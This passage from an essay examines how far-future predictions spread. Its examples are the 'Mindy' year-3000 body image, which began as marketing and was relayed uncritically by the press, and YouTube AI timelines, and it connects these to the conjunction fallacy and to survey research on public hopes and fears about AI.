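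According to the Australian Museum's *What will we look like in the future?*, many predictions of this kind rest on the "fanciful idea" that body parts grow with use and shrink without it. In Arizona State University's *How will humans look 1,000 years from now?*, Donald Johanson, who discovered the fossil skeleton known as Lucy, says he expects people to look "just pretty much like ourselves".

On the day of the *Mail*'s story, Futurism (2022) called the research "lazy spam intended to juice search engine results". Search engines treat a link from a popular site as a sign that a page is worth reading, so a company rises in the results if newspapers link to it, and a grotesque picture is an easy way to get those links. Futurism also found that the "health and wellness expert" the post cited on the spine had a business degree and worked for a site that sold massage lotion. Petra Maass, who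 teaches biological anthropology in South Africa, then told News24 (2022) that Mindy was "a vast exaggeration".

### How reporters described the source

Other outlets kept repeating the story. In a convenience sample of 17 articles that relayed it with little or no criticism, 15 named TollFreeForwarding. Cult of Mac's *Take a glimpse at the tech-obsessed mutants of the future* credited Maple Holistics, where the wellness expert worked, and What If named no company. None of the 17 mentioned that TollFreeForwarding sells phone numbers. ITV News' *'Tech neck' and 'text claw'* (2022) called it a "US technology company", and Newshub's *Grotesque model reveals what people could look like in year 3000* (2022) called it a "telecommunications company".

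Reporters rarely hid the source, but they often made it sound scientific. In 11 of the 17 articles, they credited "researchers" or "scientists". *Humans in year 3000 'will have text claw thumb'* (Qadri, *Independent*) described the blog post as "a new study". A reader could see the company's name and still reasonably assume that it had done some research.

The word "model" caused more confusion. Mindy was a 3D model, a digital sculpture made by a designer, but scientists also use the word for a calculation that predicts something. Geo News' *Terrifying AI model shows what humans would look like in year 3000* (2022) credited Mindy to artificial intelligence, though it also quotes the company on its 3D designer. Prensa Latina's *3D artificial intelligence model to predict tech impact on humans* made the same mistake in its headline. Straight Arrow's *How technology could transform the human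 body by year 3000* described "an AI-generated human" on a page that displays a perfect reliability score from the ratings company NewsGuard.

The story also reached sites that readers might expect to be careful. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Humans May Have Abnormalities in the Future* appears to be the same story, taken from Tech Times, which took it from Interesting Engineering. StudyFinds, a site that summarises academic research, covered Mindy as a study. When readers objected, its editors added a note saying they take no position on the research they publish, and invited anyone who disagreed to "debunk to your delight". Genetic Literacy Project's *Claw-like hands, second eyelids and 90-degree elbows* (2022) reprinted part of the piece, including a remark about the site's "neutral stand". Neutrality is a weak defence, because people read such a site partly to have someone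 else filter the research.

### A date that moved by 900 years

Cult of Mac's article presents Mindy as a human of 2100. It is probably about two years older than the post that Futurism found, because it describes as recent a report that phones make spikes grow on people's skulls, which was in the news in June 2019. During the pandemic, the Irish trade site HRHeadquarters also gave the date as 2100 in *Future human reveals how increased reliance on technology could change the human*, and added as new evidence a 27% rise in Irish searches for "back pain". By November 2022, the date given for Mindy had changed to the year 3000.

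Later writers dropped more of the context. Poterianko (2023), in *Hook hands, hump and double eyelids*, credited "scientists" with revealing the woman of the future. BGR's *This is what humans might evolve to look like* (2024) began with scientists and a "computer simulation", and said only near the end that the predictions had no deep scientific basis. A month later, an article with the same title in The Dawsonite (2024), on a website of Dawson College in Quebec, opened with the same text. The date went back to 2100 in dev.ua's *Scientists predict that by 2100, humans could have hunchbacks, claw-like hands*. What If then gave Mindy a bigger head, and explained that her brain was smaller because people might leave problem-solving to AI and quantum computers.

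| When | Outlet | Mindy's date | Her makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 2019 | Cult of Mac | 2100 | "A group of experts" at Maple Holistics |
| During the pandemic | HRHeadquarters | 2100 | A telecommunications company |
| November 2022 | ITV News | 3000 | A technology company and "researchers" |
| November 2022 | Geo News | 3000 | "Researchers", with AI |
| July 2024 | BGR | 3000 | "Scientists", with the company named near the end |
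| Probably September 2025 | dev.ua | 2100 | "Scientists" |
| By December 2025 | What If | A thousand years from now | "A group of medical researchers" |

Almost the same figure of Mindy was used for both 2100 and 3000, so nobody can have worked out either date. Futurism's exposé did not stop the story, just as Oliver Curry's denials did not stop the one about seven-foot giants.

Other firms have used the same approach. In 2019 a futurist presented "Emma", an office worker of about twenty years in the future, with a hunched back and red eyes. In June 2023 a furniture seller, Furniture At Work, commissioned "Anna", a remote worker of 2100 who also had a hunched back and red eyes, from working in bed. Know Your Meme's *Daily Mail Roasted For Trying To Pass Withered Troll Woman As Model* (2023) noted that the *Mail* had covered both, so its readers had been told that both office work and remote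 work would deform them. Many readers noticed that a furniture seller had paid for Anna and made jokes about her.

### Who watches the timelines

The evidence about the audience for AI timelines consists mostly of view counts and comments. A February 2025 copy of the page for Enalls's channel, Future Business Tech, shows 29 videos with between 4,100 and 1.7 million views each and a median of 112,000. The two most popular videos account for more than a third of the total of about 8.2 million views. The page doesn't list titles, so we can't tell from it whether viewers come for AI, for the distant future or for something else.

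A separate list of 100 of the channel's titles, from a copy of a Future Business Tech page made a month later, includes 12 that name the year 3000 or later. One of them, "The Year 3000 & Beyond: 300 Future Technologies", is the longest film on the list at five and a quarter hours. Enalls evidently thinks there is demand for films about the far future. Having an existing audience matters too. The re-upload of Venture City's AI film, *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, apparently had 19 views after a year on the video site Rumble.

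Future Business Tech's video *The 10 Stages of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) ends with a "God-Like AI". One viewer congratulated the channel on reaching a million views. A copy of the page shows thirteen comments, and no commenter asks for a source. Some viewers are excited or frightened, one is more worried about the people who will control AI than about AI itself, and another describes the plot of an unfinished story about a machine that creates the universe. Two object to the later stages. One of them corrects the video's account of early AI at length and dismisses everything after superintelligence as "mere human speculation".

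People also write their own versions. On a physics discussion site, Ivan Seeking started a thread called *Describe the world in the year 3000*, which reached thirty posts. The answers include a mind made of all people and things that calls itself "The Big Kahuna", a library in Poland that restarts civilisation, and several jokes borrowed from television. One member joked that Americans would elect a black president in the year 10,000. After Barack Obama's election, somebody came back to ask "how do you feel now?" Nobody took up another member's invitation to calculate the odds of a catastrophe in the next 991 years.

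The Long Now Foundation took Future Timeline fairly seriously, but not as a set of forecasts. Brown recommended the site to readers for whom ten thousand years "just isn't enough zeroes" and called it "chockfull of links and ideas". The only prediction Brown mentioned was one by astronomers, that our galaxy will merge with Andromeda in about three billion years. Brown's readers saw the site's warning along with the link, but few of Mindy's readers saw it.

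None of this shows how many people believe the timelines. A view means only that somebody started a video, and the few viewers who comment are unusual. Researchers don't seem to have asked viewers, before and after watching, what they thought would happen, although such a study would be easy to do.

### Why detail makes a story convincing

Adding a detail to a prediction cannot make it more likely, because the detail is one more thing that has to come true. But people often judge the more detailed version to be more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

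In a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, students read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They then chose which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

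Critics have suggested that some students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Another experiment avoids this problem and is closer to what timelines do. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

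Each analyst saw only one version, so none could misread it by comparing it with the other. The suspension seemed more than three times as likely when the invasion was given as a reason for it. Timelines constantly give reasons of this kind. For example, Venture City's prediction that humans will have their energy rationed would look odd by itself, but it seems natural after several minutes about super AIs that need the power.

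Video may add to the effect, because imagining an event can make it seem more likely, and a film about the year 3000 gives viewers the images. In John Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), people who were asked to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election then thought that candidate was more likely to win.

To see how quickly the chances fall, suppose a timeline depends on ten steps:

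1. Machines match people at all mental work.
2. They design better machines.
3. Superintelligence follows.
4. Humanity survives it.
5. Scanners can copy a brain in full detail.
6. The copy works as a mind.
7. Most people choose to upload themselves.
8. Robots learn to mine asteroids on a huge scale.
9. They build a Dyson sphere.
10. The uploaded minds move in.

If each of the ten steps has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An 80% chance is generous for most of the steps, since it is what the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave the arrival of AGI before 2100. At 90% a step, the chance of all ten is 35%, and each step needs just over 93% for all ten to be more likely than not. These figures don't account for whether the steps happen on the predicted dates.

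This kind of multiplication can also mislead. Anyone can make a prediction look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps and giving each one a slightly low probability. And 11% is the chance of only one path to a Dyson sphere, so it doesn't show that a Dyson sphere is unlikely. People might also build one without uploading anybody, or without superintelligence. If there were five paths, each with an 11% chance, and only one could happen, the chance of a Dyson sphere would be 55%.

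The experiments used single sentences and events a year or so away, so we can only guess how strong the effect is in a film about the next thousand years. Asking for counts instead of percentages may reduce it. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. About 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When the question was how many men out of 100, 25% did. A viewer could imagine 100 worlds in which AGI arrives and ask in how many of them anybody encloses the Sun by 3100.

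### The hopes and fears people bring with them

A story may also convince people because they have heard it before. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four recurring hopes for AI, each with a matching fear. The timelines contain all four pairs.

| Hope | Matching fear | Example from a timeline |
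|---|---|---|
| Living forever | Losing one's humanity | Uploaded minds merge with AI |
| A life without work | Becoming unnecessary | The working week in developed countries falls to 20 hours |
| Having every wish met | Losing touch with other people | City centres empty as everyone stays at home in virtual reality |
| Power over others | Machines rebelling | Discontented AIs start the "Peer Proof Wars" |

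Cave and Dihal studied mostly Western, English-language works, and the makers of the best-known timelines draw on similar works, so the matching themes aren't surprising. The match suggests that the makers rely on a common stock of stories more than on research. But an old hope can still come true, as flight did after people had told stories about it for thousands of years.

The hopes excite people less than the timelines might suggest. In *"Scary Robots"*, Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal (2019) presented all eight themes to 1,078 people in Britain. Only two, AI making life easier and AI extending life, produced more excitement than concern.

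These hopes and fears also change slowly. In September 2026 the *New York Times* asked a handful of 10-year-olds about life in 2050. *Kids of 2026 Make Futuristic Predictions* (Novak, 2026) compared their answers with what American children in the mid-1970s had expected of the year 2000. The earlier children had looked forward to robot servants and undersea homes, and had worried about a third world war and people losing their jobs. Despite the fifty years of computing in between, the new answers were remarkably similar, with one child predicting robot butlers for "higher-class citizens". However, these were a few children picked by a newspaper, not a survey sample.

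Surveys of adults cover the next few decades at most, so they don't show what people expect of the year 3000. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of AI experts. In a Pew survey of June 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. An optimistic timeline therefore reaches an audience that is more uneasy than enthusiastic about AI. The surveys don't show whether watching one changes anyone's views.

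Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) came closer to testing the effect of such stories in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. A common complaint is that talk of AI destroying humanity draws attention away from the harm it already does, for example through biased decisions. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, Hoes and Gilardi showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks.

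The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more throughout. This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, and so against the charge that timelines distract the public. The evidence is indirect, though, because participants answered right after reading a few headlines, whereas fans of a YouTube channel may watch for hours over several years. The experiments also measured worry, and many timelines are more likely to produce wonder.

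### Arguments for and against making them

The simplest defence of the timelines is that they are entertainment and viewers know it. In *The next 5,000 years*, written for Future Timeline, the novelist Drew Wagar (2016) said that such predictions would almost certainly be wrong, "but it's a fun exercise". It would be unreasonable to expect a probability for his prediction that ships in 7516 will need no crew because they will themselves be specially built human beings.

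The makers don't always keep to this defence. Venture City promises both "predictions" and a "sci-fi documentary" in the description of its AI film, and Enalls advertises his videos as "well-researched". Critics can fairly object if a maker uses research to attract viewers and then calls the result fiction when somebody checks it.

Novelists have a better reason to use the timelines, because a story set in 2700 needs a consistent background whether or not it is accurate. Mooneyham and Pacotti both had writers in mind. But in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part III*, Warren Yoder argues that reverence for science fiction has allowed technology leaders "to recast puffery as serious prediction". Yoder is criticizing powerful people with products to sell, and it seems unfair to apply the criticism to a hobbyist with a website. Still, hobbyists and technology leaders use the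 same stock of images, and a viewer who has seen ten films about godlike AI may find a chief executive's version more plausible because it is familiar.

Another defence is that the long run is easier to predict than it looks. In OnlySky's three visions of the year 3000, Dale McGowan writes that life in 2100 could go hundreds of ways, but that a thousand years will cancel out much of the noise and leave a few broad possibilities. Some randomness does behave like this, such as the proportion of heads in a long run of coin tosses, which settles close to half. But the gap between the numbers of heads and tails usually grows, from about 10 after a hundred tosses to about 100 after ten thousand.

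History seems closer to the gap than to the proportion, because each event changes the conditions for the next. Tetlock's forecasters were also less accurate over 25 years than over five. McGowan's three outcomes, like Bostrom's four, are likely to be right only if they stay broad, but McGowan adds specific details such as a "New Renaissance" in the early 2200s.

The Long Now Foundation recommended Future Timeline as a way to help people think further ahead. It probably does help some readers, such as those who have never thought past 2050, but nobody seems to have tested this. A list that people can argue with is more likely to help than a film they only watch. The physics forum, where members kept correcting one another's imagined futures, may have been better practice at thinking ahead than either.

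The most serious complaint is that the timelines discredit careful work. *AI 2027* is also a story about superintelligence with dates attached, and readers who have learned to laugh at "God-Like AI" may laugh at it too without noticing the probabilities and published models behind it. There is no direct evidence of how often this happens. Careful forecasters can reply that they publish their results, including the bad ones, which makers of timelines to the year 3000 cannot do, but this only helps with readers who look at those results.

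Warnings would help more if they were harder to remove. TollFreeForwarding called Mindy's features exaggerated, but only near the end of a long post. ITV News repeated the word, while most of the other outlets left it out. Future Timeline's warning is just as easy to lose because it is in the site's description of itself, which somebody copying the entry on seven-foot humans won't include. A probability in each entry's headline would be more likely to be copied with the entry.
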